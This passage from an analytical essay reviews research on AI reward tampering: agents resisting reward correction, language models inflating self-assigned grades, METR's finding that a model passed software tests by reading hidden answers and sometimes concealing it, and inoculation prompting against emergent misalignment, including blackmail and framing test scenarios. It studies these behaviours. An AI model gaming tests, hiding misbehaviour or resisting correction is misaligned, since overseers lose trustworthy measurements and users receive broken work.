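This remedy doesn't stop the robot from using the photograph. If the current reward function receives only the camera image, it still gives the photograph a 1. Ring and Orseau note that Schmidhuber's own design would still use the delusion box. Everitt and colleagues therefore combine the remedy with Hibbard's idea by using a reward function that takes the agent's beliefs as its input. That function must match the way the agent encodes its beliefs. If further training changed the encoding so that (0.9, 0.1) came to mean what (0.1, 0.9) had meant before, the same function would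 reward the opposite behaviour.

Judging the future by the present reward function also gives an agent a reason to resist correction. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid containing rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user will correct it if the agent passes by, and the agent can flip the rewards itself by standing on certain squares. The best behaviour for each of four agents is different:

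| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Makes both rewards positive and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Judges by the present function and plans for changes to it | Avoids the user and the squares, and collects rocks |
| Judges by the present function and plans as if it will never change | Avoids neither the user nor the correction, and ends up collecting diamonds |
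| Tries to find out what the user intends | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |

The second agent has substantively succeeded by its own reward function, but the user gets rocks. The third agent doesn't resist changes to its reward function, because its plans ignore what a later reward function would make it do. For the same reason, it won't protect its reward function from accidental changes, so the better design depends on whether the user is more worried about accidents or about being unable to make corrections.

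The fourth agent treats the user's instructions as evidence about a reward function it never observes. It can't change that function, but it may go too far in seeking evidence. Everitt and colleagues mention that it might forcefully interrogate the user. The designer also has to specify how the user's behaviour relates to the intended reward, because the agent can't learn this from data without observing that reward.

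These results all depend on assumptions about what can affect what, including that the reward function influences the world only through the agent's actions. That assumption fails if other people can read the reward function, because the agent may then change it to persuade them that it will cooperate. The paper derives its results from causal diagrams and leaves experiments to future work. Its remedies remove a motive for tampering, but the designer still has to choose a good reward function.

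### Reward as evidence

If de Font-Reaulx is right that reward is evidence about a hidden quantity, people and animals resemble the fourth agent. He argues that nothing in a human being could both drive learning and be what the person ultimately pursues. Innate signals from food, sex and injury are simple enough to drive learning. But if people ultimately pursued those signals, science and love would be only means to them, and the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produced them. Acquired goals, such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish, are better candidates for what people ultimately pursue. But people have to learn those goals, and they need some other target to learn them from.

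He calls this view *evidentialism* and the hidden quantity *basic value*. The learning rule can stay the same. In *temporal-difference learning*, a creature corrects its estimates by their errors, much as the Atari program DQN did. If *V* is its estimate for a situation, and it moves from *s* to *s*′ and receives a signal *r*, then

δ = *r* + *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

new *V*(*s*) = old *V*(*s*) + δ.

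A mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese, which gives a signal of 1. If all its estimates start at 0, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and its estimate for the sound rises to 1. The next time, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the mouse learns nothing more. If the cheese then fails to appear, the error is −1. The estimate of 1 is usually read as a prediction of a future signal, but de Font-Reaulx reads it as an estimate of how much basic value the sound leads to.

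The estimates will converge on basic value if the signal is unbiased, which means that it equals the basic value of each step on average. Suppose the cheese has a basic value of 1 and the signal is 0.8 on half of all occasions and 1.2 on the other half. With corrections that get smaller over time, the estimate settles at 1. (The proof assumes that the creature stores a separate estimate for each situation.)

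Learning value from a reward signal fails if the signal is systematically misleading. In de Font-Reaulx's example, basic value lies in healthy eating, but the signal responds to sugar. If a doughnut has a basic value of 0.2 and gives a signal of 1, the agent's estimate of its value goes to 1, and eating more doughnuts only confirms that estimate.

De Font-Reaulx adds that reflection can correct the estimate directly, as when someone reads that the doughnut has 600 calories and wants it less. The same kind of reasoning would protect a creature from the delusion box. Suppose it thinks a new food is equally likely to be good or bad, and expects a strong signal 90% of the time from good food and 30% of the time from bad. A strong signal should raise its confidence that the food is good from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75%. But if it knows that it set the signal itself, it would have got the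 same signal whether the food was good or bad, so its confidence should stay at 50%.

A creature that only applied the temporal-difference rule wouldn't have this protection. With a discount of 0.9 and a signal of 1 at every step, it would come to value the box at 10 and honest work at 6. De Font-Reaulx concludes that a rational agent of his kind doesn't wirehead, and this conclusion therefore depends on the agent recognising where its signals come from. People sometimes don't act on this knowledge, and he gives compulsive scrolling through bad news as an example.

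A further difficulty is that de Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. He does this to avoid claiming that values exist in the world. He imagines Kurt, who optimises for holiness, and points out that we can fully explain Kurt's psychology even if nothing is holy.

That may explain Kurt, but it isn't enough to judge whether he succeeds. If nothing is holy, nothing he does brings him closer to holiness. If basic value were whatever moves a creature most strongly, a box that moved it more than anything else would have the most basic value, and the creature inside would succeed by definition. The box's signals can be misleading only if something fixes basic value independently of the signals and the motivation they produce. De Font-Reaulx stipulates a hidden parameter that does this in his mathematical model,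 but he leaves open whether anything in the world makes real creatures' estimates accurate.

### Language models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave two small language models something close to a delusion box by using each model's grade for its own answer as its reward. They first prove that an agent that maximises such a reward will always cheat, given three assumptions: cheating is always possible, it always earns the maximum of 1, and honest work always earns less. With the hospital robot's numbers, doing one step of honest work and then using the photograph from then on is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6, while using the photograph from the start is worth 10. The difference is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, whatever the discount factor. The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, so the experiment matters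 more than the proof.

The models were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. Africa and Ting trained them for 500 rounds on each task under three conditions:

- *Control*: the reward was an external score for the answer.
- *Honest*: the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the external score.
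- *Selfgrade*: the model's own grade was the reward.

When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. The average grade on summaries exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.92 in the self-grading condition and by 0.55 in the honest condition. Control over the reward can explain only the 0.37 difference between these gaps. On film reviews, the gap in the self-grading condition was only about 0.20, and in the honest condition the models showed almost no overconfidence on reviews or arithmetic.

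The name "honest" is a little misleading, since nothing in that condition rewarded the model for grading accurately. The external score for summaries also measured how much their wording overlapped with a reference summary. A good summary in different words would score badly, so some of the apparent overconfidence may come from this scoring method.

The models didn't always stop doing the task when they cheated. Mistral inflated its grades but still got about 75% of its arithmetic right. When Llama wrote summaries, its reward no longer depended on the text at all, so training did not favour better summaries.

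Llama did almost perfectly on the specified goal, a high grade, but the accuracy figures show that it failed at the intended one. The experiment doesn't show that either model wanted reward, since a model could learn to write "1" without representing reward at all. Both models are also far smaller than the leading systems of the time, and writing down a high number is about the simplest form of tampering.

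Africa and Ting recommend keeping a model's self-assessment separate from its reward, which removed much of the grade inflation in their tests. They warn that this may not be enough for a more capable model. Such a model might realise that the grades it gives itself influence whether people trust or deploy it, and inflate them even if they had no effect on its reward.

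## Software tests passed by breaking the rules

Llama could inflate its reward because it graded its own summaries. In most tests of language models, someone else grades the answers, usually with a program. A model can sometimes still pass without doing the work, and in June 2026 one model did this so often that its evaluators couldn't say how capable it was.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and reported three very different scores. The scores differ only in how METR treated runs in which Sol broke the rules, so choosing between them means deciding whether the way a model passes a test is part of the goal.

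### Measuring ability in hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the *50% time horizon*. It is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

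METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The suite has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the result of each. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve of this form to the results:

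P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*).

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the horizon and *k* controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 1/2. With a horizon of 2 hours and *k* = 1, the model should complete 67% of one-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The curve describes an average, so the chance of success on a particular task at the horizon need not be 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

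Results on a few long tasks can change the horizon a lot. Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of sixteen-hour tasks, which gives a horizon of 16 hours. If it completed two thirds of the sixteen-hour tasks instead, its odds of success would be 4 to 1 at one hour and 2 to 1 at sixteen. On the fitted curve, the odds halve each time the task gets sixteen times longer, so they would reach 1 to 1 at 256 hours. An improvement of 17 percentage points would multiply the horizon by 16, even though no task was longer than sixteen hours. METR warned in May 2026 that its suite gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours.

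### Three horizons for one model

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows to improve the result, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. In some runs, Sol obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same supporting software.

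To find such runs, METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and then several people review whatever these flag. METR normally counts a run as a failure if the reviewers conclude that the model cheated. For Sol it also reported the results of two other treatments:

| Runs in which Sol broke the rules | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
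| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The interval in the middle row extends past five years of full-time work because excluding the rule-breaking runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by the standard count. OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information, though METR says the review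 didn't change its conclusions.

Other sources of uncertainty in time horizons seem small by comparison. In its published estimates, METR treats the human time for each task as exact, though it may come from only a few people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend over time is much more robust, with doubling times changing by less than 10% in every variation tried.

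Multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

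Sol was probably not the first model whose score depended on whether rule-breaking counted. In *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, Smith reports that an earlier OpenAI model had a time horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours if gaming the test counts. The article is labelled "AI-generated", so these figures may be unreliable. If they are right, counting rule-breaking changed that model's horizon by a factor of about 2, compared with 24 for Sol.

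METR published new measurements in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents them and also warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new suite includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. These results don't settle which of Sol's three horizons was most accurate, because Astra is a later model and the suite has changed.

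The November update also includes tasks without an automatic check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none of them useful. A model can't pass such a task by exploiting a bug in a checking program, but it could still try to impress the researchers with work that only looks good.

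### What each count measures

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks. It solves four properly, passes three by breaking the rules and fails three.

| Rule-breaking runs | Calculation | Success rate | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 4/10 | 40% | How often the model does the task as set |
| Left out | 4/7 | 57% | How often it succeeds when it keeps to the rules |
| Count as successes | 7/10 | 70% | How often the checking program records a pass |

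Someone deciding whether to let the model work unsupervised should look at the 40%. The 70% is more useful to a security team worried about what the model might achieve, whether or not it follows the rules, provided that systems outside the test have similar weaknesses. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) rightly notes that the evaluation doesn't establish that Sol can reliably do 270 hours of human work.

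The model could have solved anywhere from four to seven of the tasks properly. None of the three rates gives the exact number, because the model never made a proper attempt at three tasks. The 57% would be a good estimate if those three were as hard as the others. But a model may well look for shortcuts on harder tasks, in which case 57% is too high. It may also take a shortcut on a task it could easily have done. Everitt and colleagues tried to separate ability from effort by testing the parts of a task on their own. An evaluator here could fix the weakness in the test and run the three tasks again.

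Even the 40% may be too high, because METR can only fail the cheating it detects. If one of the four proper solutions broke the rules undetected, the true figure is 30%. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt. It would worry more about a future model that seemed to misbehave much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

METR also believes that the prompts in its supporting software and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. The rate of three breaches in ten therefore applies to the model under a particular set of instructions. Suppose clearer wording led the model to attempt those three tasks properly, and it solved one. It would then have solved five tasks and failed five, and all three methods of counting would give 50%.

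OpenAI's explanation fits this. In its system card for Sol, which Transformer quotes, OpenAI attributes the behaviour to "overeagerness to complete the task" and "interpreting user instructions too permissively". OpenAI also tested Sol in simulations based on its employees' real coding tasks. In about 1 in 400 of these, Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Because the simulations were based on ordinary work, this rate isn't comparable with the one in METR's tests, but it suggests that the behaviour doesn't depend entirely on the artificial setting of those tests.

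The wording of a prompt can also determine whether a model has broken a rule, since one prompt may allow what another forbids (some developers have experimented with this in training). METR's standard method at least fixed in advance that cheating counts as failure, though reviewers still have to classify each run after seeing it. If they could also choose afterwards how to score cheating, they could give the model in the example any of the three scores, and a good result would show very little.

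### Getting the ball into the hole

In *The Grasshopper*, the philosopher Bernard Suits (1978) distinguishes two goals a golfer has. The first is to get the ball into the hole, a state we can describe without mentioning golf. Suits calls this the *prelusory goal*, from the Latin for "before the game". The second, the *lusory goal*, is to win, which means getting the ball into the hole in fewer strokes than anyone else by means the rules permit.

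The rules of golf forbid the most efficient way to get the ball into the hole, which is to carry it there and drop it in. Players accept this restriction because without it there would be no game. Suits sums up game-playing as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

On this account, nobody can win by cheating. A runner who cuts across the track may reach the finishing line first, but she hasn't won, because she didn't run the race. In the example with ten tasks, the model reaches the prelusory goal seven times and wins four times.

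Craig Lehman (1981), in *Can Cheaters Play the Game?*, objects that Suits's account is too strict. Some baseball pitchers have illegally doctored the ball and won, and hardly anyone concludes that no baseball took place. One could reply that the league's records and winning in Suits's sense are different things, or that baseball as people actually play it tolerates some rule-breaking. The second reply requires someone to decide which breaches are serious enough to spoil a win, and METR's reviewers have to make the same sort of judgement about a strategy that the instructions don't mention.

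Suits distinguishes a cheat, who wants the result but disregards the rules, from a trifler, who keeps the rules but doesn't care about the result. A chess player who uses legal moves just to arrange the pieces in a pretty pattern is a trifler. Other players want to win fairly but have misunderstood the rules. OpenAI's phrase about permissive interpretation makes Sol sound like one of these, while "overeagerness" makes it sound more like a cheat. METR adds that Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. A list of passes and failures can't show whether Sol cheated or misunderstood the rules, because the same breach would appear in it either way.

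A means can serve an end by leading to it or by being part of it. J. L. Ackrill (1974), in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*, contrasts buying a golf club with putting. A golfer buys a club so that she can play golf, and she loses nothing if a friend gives her one instead. But putting is part of playing golf, so if the friend putts for her, she misses some of what she came for.

Offering someone the result without the means can therefore help show what they want. A commuter walking to work because of a bus strike will be glad of a lift. A climber halfway up a mountain will probably refuse a helicopter ride to the summit, even though it would certainly get her there. The same person can answer differently on different days. For example, a climber who has broken her leg will accept the helicopter ride.

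A software test differs somewhat from both cases. METR wants to know what the model can do, and a pass is evidence of that only if the model passed by solving the task. METR has no use for the finished solutions, and it doesn't value hard work for its own sake, the way a climber might. The rules of the test keep the result informative, unlike the rules of golf, which make the game harder so that there is something to play.

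Breaking the rules can be worse for a customer than for a dishonest golfer, who at least gets the ball into the hole. Suppose a customer asks a model to make a faulty program pass its tests. She wants a working program and uses the tests to check that she has one. If the model gets the tests to pass without fixing the fault, the program is still broken and she can no longer rely on the tests to reveal the fault. But if she only wants a file converted from one format to another, she may not care how the model does it, as long as the file is right and nothing else is harmed.

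### Turning a rule into a penalty

A defender of reward maximisation can reply that we don't need a separate idea of permitted means. If the designer dislikes rule-breaking, she can subtract reward for it, so that the agent that wins fairly gets the highest return. This works in principle, because Bowling and colleagues' utilities apply to whole histories and can therefore give a higher value to a ball that arrived by club than to one that arrived by hand.

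Setting the penalty is harder. Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 for each pass and subtracts *c* for each breach that reviewers catch. On a certain task, the model solves the problem properly 30% of the time, breaking the rules always produces a pass, and the reviewers catch half of all breaches. The expected rewards are

- honest attempt: 0.3
- breaking the rules: 1 − 0.5*c*.

METR counts a detected breach as a failure, which amounts to setting *c* = 1 because it takes away the point for the pass. (METR uses this rule to score models, not to train them.) Breaking the rules would then still be worth 0.5. Following the rules is worth more only if the penalty exceeds 1.4, or 7 if reviewers catch only one breach in ten.

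A penalty that large can discourage honest work if reviewers sometimes accuse an honest model of cheating. With *c* = 7 and a false accusation in 5% of honest attempts, an honest attempt is worth 0.3 − 0.05 × 7 = −0.05, so the model would do better to refuse the task and get 0. A higher penalty would deter cheating more, but would make honest work even less attractive.

Once the penalty is part of the reward, the total doesn't show which features of a history were the goal and which were limits on pursuing it. Suppose Anna wants to play golf, while Ben only wants the ball in the hole but hates paying fines. If someone fines every breach heavily enough, a reward of 1 for holing the ball with a club and 0 for anything else describes both golfers well. When nobody is watching, though, Anna still uses her club and Ben picks up the ball. A more detailed reward function could predict this by giving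 Ben different rewards for watched and unwatched breaches, but its numbers still wouldn't show that using the club is part of what Anna wants and only a nuisance to Ben.

The designer needs that distinction to decide what to penalise. Reading a programming manual during a test is probably fine, since working programmers do it all the time, but reading the answer isn't. Trying many guesses against a test the model is allowed to see might be acceptable in one task and defeat the purpose of another. METR's definition refers to "expected" constraints, but no formula determines what is expected, so whoever writes the penalties has to know what the test is for and which ways of passing would make the result useless.

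### Why follow the rules at all

Suits explains what counts as winning, but a golfer who picks up his ball may say that he doesn't care about winning and wants to go home. It would be odd to insist that he has a reason to use his club merely because golfers use clubs. Several philosophers think that action, unlike golf, has a standard that nobody can escape by not caring about it. This view is called *constitutivism* because it holds that the standard is part of what constitutes action.

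In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Christine Korsgaard compares actions with houses. A house is meant to give shelter, so one that lets in the rain is a bad house. A builder can't excuse the leak by saying that he has other standards for houses, since anyone who builds a house is already trying to make something that shelters people. Korsgaard argues that action has a function too, which is to make a person into a unified agent, the author of what she does and not just a place where impulses compete. She argues that actions do this only if they follow certain principles, including Kant's principle of acting only on rules one could will everyone to follow. People can't avoid acting, which Korsgaard calls our "plight", so they can't avoid these principles either.

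David Velleman thinks that action aims at making sense to the person who acts, much as belief aims at the truth. Because belief has this aim, someone who believes that it is raining when it isn't has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it hasn't. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), Velleman describes someone walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly realises that he doesn't know what he is doing there, and stops. On this view, a reason for an action is something that would help the agent understand himself in doing it.

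These accounts must allow for failure. If anything that fell short of the standard wasn't an action, every action would meet the standard by definition, much as the twitching robot always maximises its utility function. Korsgaard answers that an action can perform its function badly and still be an action, just as a leaking house is still a house. Suits can allow less for failure to follow rules, because on his account a cheat has stopped playing rather than played badly.

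David Enoch (2006), in *Agency, Shmagency*, grants that action may have an aim of this kind and asks why anyone should care. He imagines a sceptic who is happy to be a *shmagent*, a being very like an agent but without the aim. If Korsgaard is right, what the shmagent does doesn't count as action, but he can accept that and ask what is so good about actions. Enoch compares this with chess, where trying to checkmate the opponent may be part of playing, but a person has a reason to try only if she has a reason to play.

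Korsgaard would say that people can give up chess but can't give up acting. Enoch doesn't think this helps. A prisoner forced to play chess every day can't give up the game, but he may still have no reason to care whether he wins.

Luca Ferrero (2009) answers Enoch in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*. The prisoner can step back from chess and ask, as a person with other concerns, whether winning matters, but nobody can step back from agency in the same way, because asking for a reason and weighing the answer is already something agents do. So the shmagent's question relies on the capacity he claims to stand outside. Velleman makes a similar reply in *How We Get Along* (2009), arguing that questions about reasons make no sense from outside agency.

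Enoch responds in *Shmagency Revisited* (2011) that a sceptic may use a standard to argue against it without accepting it. Ferrero seems right that there is no neutral position from which to ask whether to be an agent. But showing that people can't help relying on a standard doesn't show that the standard is correct. Enoch can reasonably ask for an argument that it is, and the dispute continues.

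Even if Ferrero is right, his reply doesn't extend to golf or to METR's tests, because a golfer can go home and a programmer can ask whether a test is worth taking. So a test's rules don't by themselves give anyone a reason to follow them. Likewise, an aim that comes from a definition doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to pursue it. The definition of Ring and Orseau's reward-maximising agent lets us say whether the agent has done well or badly, but it doesn't make a high reward signal worth having.

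METR and the customer with the faulty program have reasons to want the rules kept. METR needs to know what Sol can do, and the customer needs a program that works. Those reasons don't depend on whether Sol shares them or has any reasons at all.

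## Rule-breaking that the training prompt permits

A developer can change the rules a model works under. In *inoculation prompting*, the developer tells the model during training that some unwanted behaviour is acceptable, or asks for it outright, and removes the instruction after training. Models trained this way often misbehave less afterwards than models trained on the same examples without the instruction.

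A model that exploits a flaw in a test hasn't won by Suits's standard or METR's, but it has done the task if the instructions asked it to exploit the flaw. It can write the same program and receive the same reward whether or not the instructions asked for this.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Write several instructions that request the unwanted behaviour.
2. Try each one on the model before training, and keep the one that brings out the behaviour most often.
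3. Add that instruction to every training prompt, and leave the example answers or the reward as they are.
4. Train the model in the usual way.
5. Remove the instruction and test the model on new tasks.

Developers usually try to fix a faulty reward. When a better test would be too expensive, or nobody knows how to write one, they can instead keep the reward and change the training prompt to permit the behaviour it rewards.

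### Asking a model to cheat at coding

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried this on Qwen 2 7B, a small language model, using short Python problems. Each prompt described a problem and gave one test. In the harshest version, every example answer was a *hack*, a program that passed the test without solving the problem. The model learned by imitating these answers, so it received no reward. The researchers then gave it new problems and ran its programs on the visible test and two hidden ones. They counted a program as correct if it passed all three, and as a hack if it passed the visible test but failed the others.

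With ordinary training prompts, the model learned to hack. When the prompts asked for code that worked only on the visible test, it hacked less and solved more problems. The researchers repeated the experiment with half the examples correct, and with a second model, Mixtral Instruct:

| Model | Share of hacks in the examples | Correct solutions, compared with the model before training |
|---|---|---|
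| Qwen 2 7B | 100% | More with two of the four requests to hack |
| Qwen 2 7B | 50% | More with every request tried |
| Mixtral Instruct | 100% | Slightly more with every request tried |
| Mixtral Instruct | 50% | Slightly more with every request tried |

Wichers and colleagues think Qwen could improve by training on nothing but hacks because it still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from them.

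Any change of prompt between training and testing might weaken what a model carries over. To check this, the researchers also tried four instructions unrelated to hacking, such as avoiding the language C# or using only lower-case letters, and these worked much worse. Training with ordinary prompts and asking for a general solution only at test time also did worse than training with any of the prompts that requested hacking.

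In preliminary runs, longer training seemed to weaken the method's protection. The method also made another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, more likely to hack when asked to and more willing to follow harmful instructions in general. Suppressing a fault also doesn't teach a model the skill that should replace it. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that, on problems about greatest common divisors, the method rarely produced models that rejected a user's wrong answer and supplied the right one.

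### How much is left to learn

Wichers and colleagues' explanation is that a model which already cheats on request has little to learn from examples of cheating. In their summary of the work, they say the instruction removes the pressure to internalise the behaviour. Their rough formula is

change in cheating under ordinary prompts = *k* × (rate in the training examples − rate the instruction produces before training),

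where *k* measures how far the effect of training carries over from one prompt to the other. Suppose a model cheats 5% of the time under ordinary prompts and 80% of the time on request, every training example is a cheat, and *k* is 1. Training with the request raises the ordinary rate by 20 points, to 25%. Training without it raises the rate by 95 points, to 100%.

In tests on GPT-4.1 mini that used traits such as brevity and playfulness instead of cheating, *k* was consistently close to 1. The formula also explains why the model failed to learn either trait when the researchers trained it on answers that were both playful and empathetic, using prompts that asked for playfulness. Playful answers tend to be empathetic anyway, so the prompts also elicited empathy, and training did not need to teach it.

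The formula fails for Qwen 2 7B, though. None of the requests made that model hack before training, so by the formula they should have given no protection, but they did. Wichers and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's poor ability to follow instructions, but that doesn't explain why the requests worked.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) applies similar reasoning to reward, treating it as pressure on the model to give a response more often than it otherwise would. Up to a constant factor, the pressure is the logarithm of the ratio between the rate that the reward favours and the rate before training. Suppose the reward favours a rate of 80% for a certain hack. If the model starts at 1%, the pressure is log₂(80/1) ≈ 6.3. If the instruction has already raised the rate to 40%, the pressure is log₂(80/40) = 1. The instruction removes most of the pressure, even though the hack and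 the feedback on it are the same.

### Cheating that spreads to other tasks

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) describes models that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that these models went on to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious people, sabotage safety research and pretend to share their developers' aims.

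Anthropic's researchers then stated in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable. The models still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to wider misbehaviour. The added statement was the most reliable remedy they tested. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect more cautiously, as a substantial reduction in wider misbehaviour.

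Jose and Stastny repeated the comparison on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They made the tests wrong for 103 coding problems, so that a model could pass only by cheating, and included hints on how to cheat. They ran the training five times for each version of the instructions. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so on nearly every problem.

The researchers then tested the models for misbehaviour in other settings. In one scenario, the model learns that its company may install a system that can detect misaligned AI, and it has information it could use as blackmail to prevent the installation. In another, the model is a trading assistant whose role will grow if a human manager is caught breaking the law, and it could frame one. The overall score averaged ten measures, and a higher score meant worse behaviour. Models that had cheated without permission scored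 between 0.25 and 0.36, while models that had cheated with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute also tried to reproduce Anthropic's result, but reported no measurable benefit from permission on the models they tested.

Where the effect does appear, rewards alone don't show what a model has learned to succeed at. Two copies of Llama can both earn nearly full reward for cheating at code while only one becomes more likely to frame a colleague. In CoinRun, the designers had to change the levels to change what the agent learned, but here only the instruction in the training prompt changes.

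In reinforcement learning, each copy of the model writes its own attempts, so permission may change what the model does or thinks before receiving the reward. In Anthropic's training, the model reasoned before answering, and the grader never saw the reasoning. Wichers and colleagues avoided this problem by training on identical answers, but their models received no reward. Together, the two kinds of experiment support the conclusion better than either does alone.

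This difference may also explain why general permission worked for Anthropic, while Wichers and colleagues got their best results from quite specific requests. Mallen, one of Wichers's co-authors, suspects a simple mechanical reason. A model writing its own attempts may cheat only in ways that the permission has already made likely, whereas someone else's examples may contain cheats it would never have produced.

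### Permission or a cue

A model trained with a prompt that permits cheating might learn to cheat when that text is present without understanding it as permission. It might then behave well afterwards simply because the text is gone. Similarly, a dog that climbs on the sofa only when a blanket is there has connected the blanket with the sofa, but needn't understand that the blanket means it is allowed.

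If the instruction were only a cue, removing it should suppress everything the model learned alongside it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues tested this in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the model answered in English but still used capitals, so only the trait named in the instruction was suppressed.

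When Riché and Warncke replicated this in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026), the instruction instead suppressed both traits. In some of their other experiments, irrelevant instructions suppressed traits too. They also reworded the instruction thousands of times, so that no fixed text could act as a cue. This usually brought back the trait they wanted to keep, but often brought back the unwanted one as well. They conclude that cues explain part of the effect in at least some cases, though they can't say how much. Their models were fairly weak, and each result came from a single training run.

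Another test is to give the model an instruction with the opposite meaning. A model that understood permission should behave well when told not to do something. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a data set containing 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Models trained on these answers without the instruction gave Hitler as their name 31% of the time. Most of the inoculated models, which were trained with it, almost never did so by default, but did so nearly every time when the instruction was restored. They also gave Hitler as their name at substantial rates when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", though the rates varied widely between training runs.

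Tan and colleagues found something similar with a model trained on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Telling it "You write secure code" brought back some of its misbehaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that models responded more to an invented marker in the instruction than to the instruction's meaning.

Most of these results come from training a model to imitate answers it hadn't written. Dubiński and colleagues tried something closer to reinforcement learning by training GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers to trivia questions. The model then gave no misaligned answers under an instruction that meant the opposite of the training instruction. Under the exact training instruction, it still gave them about 12% of the time, compared with 22% after training on another model's answers. Training Qwen3-32B on its own answers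 didn't reliably help.

The cue doesn't have to be a particular form of words either. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) inoculated small Qwen models against several kinds of bad advice. On average, the 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no added instruction and 48.1% with the training instruction. The researchers then tried many other instructions and compared the model's internal state just before it answered with its average state during training. The closer the two states were, the more the model misbehaved, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.67 for similarity between the texts of the instructions. The internal state might represent permission or something like "malicious assistant", and a correlation doesn't show that it caused the behaviour.

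A model that had only learned a cue should lose all its protection when the cue returns. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that some protection remained even with the training instruction present. In the same experiments, strong requests for the bad trait reduced misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%. Requests for the trait also worked better than placebo instructions, so the content of the instruction matters, as Wichers and colleagues' results with unrelated instructions had already suggested.

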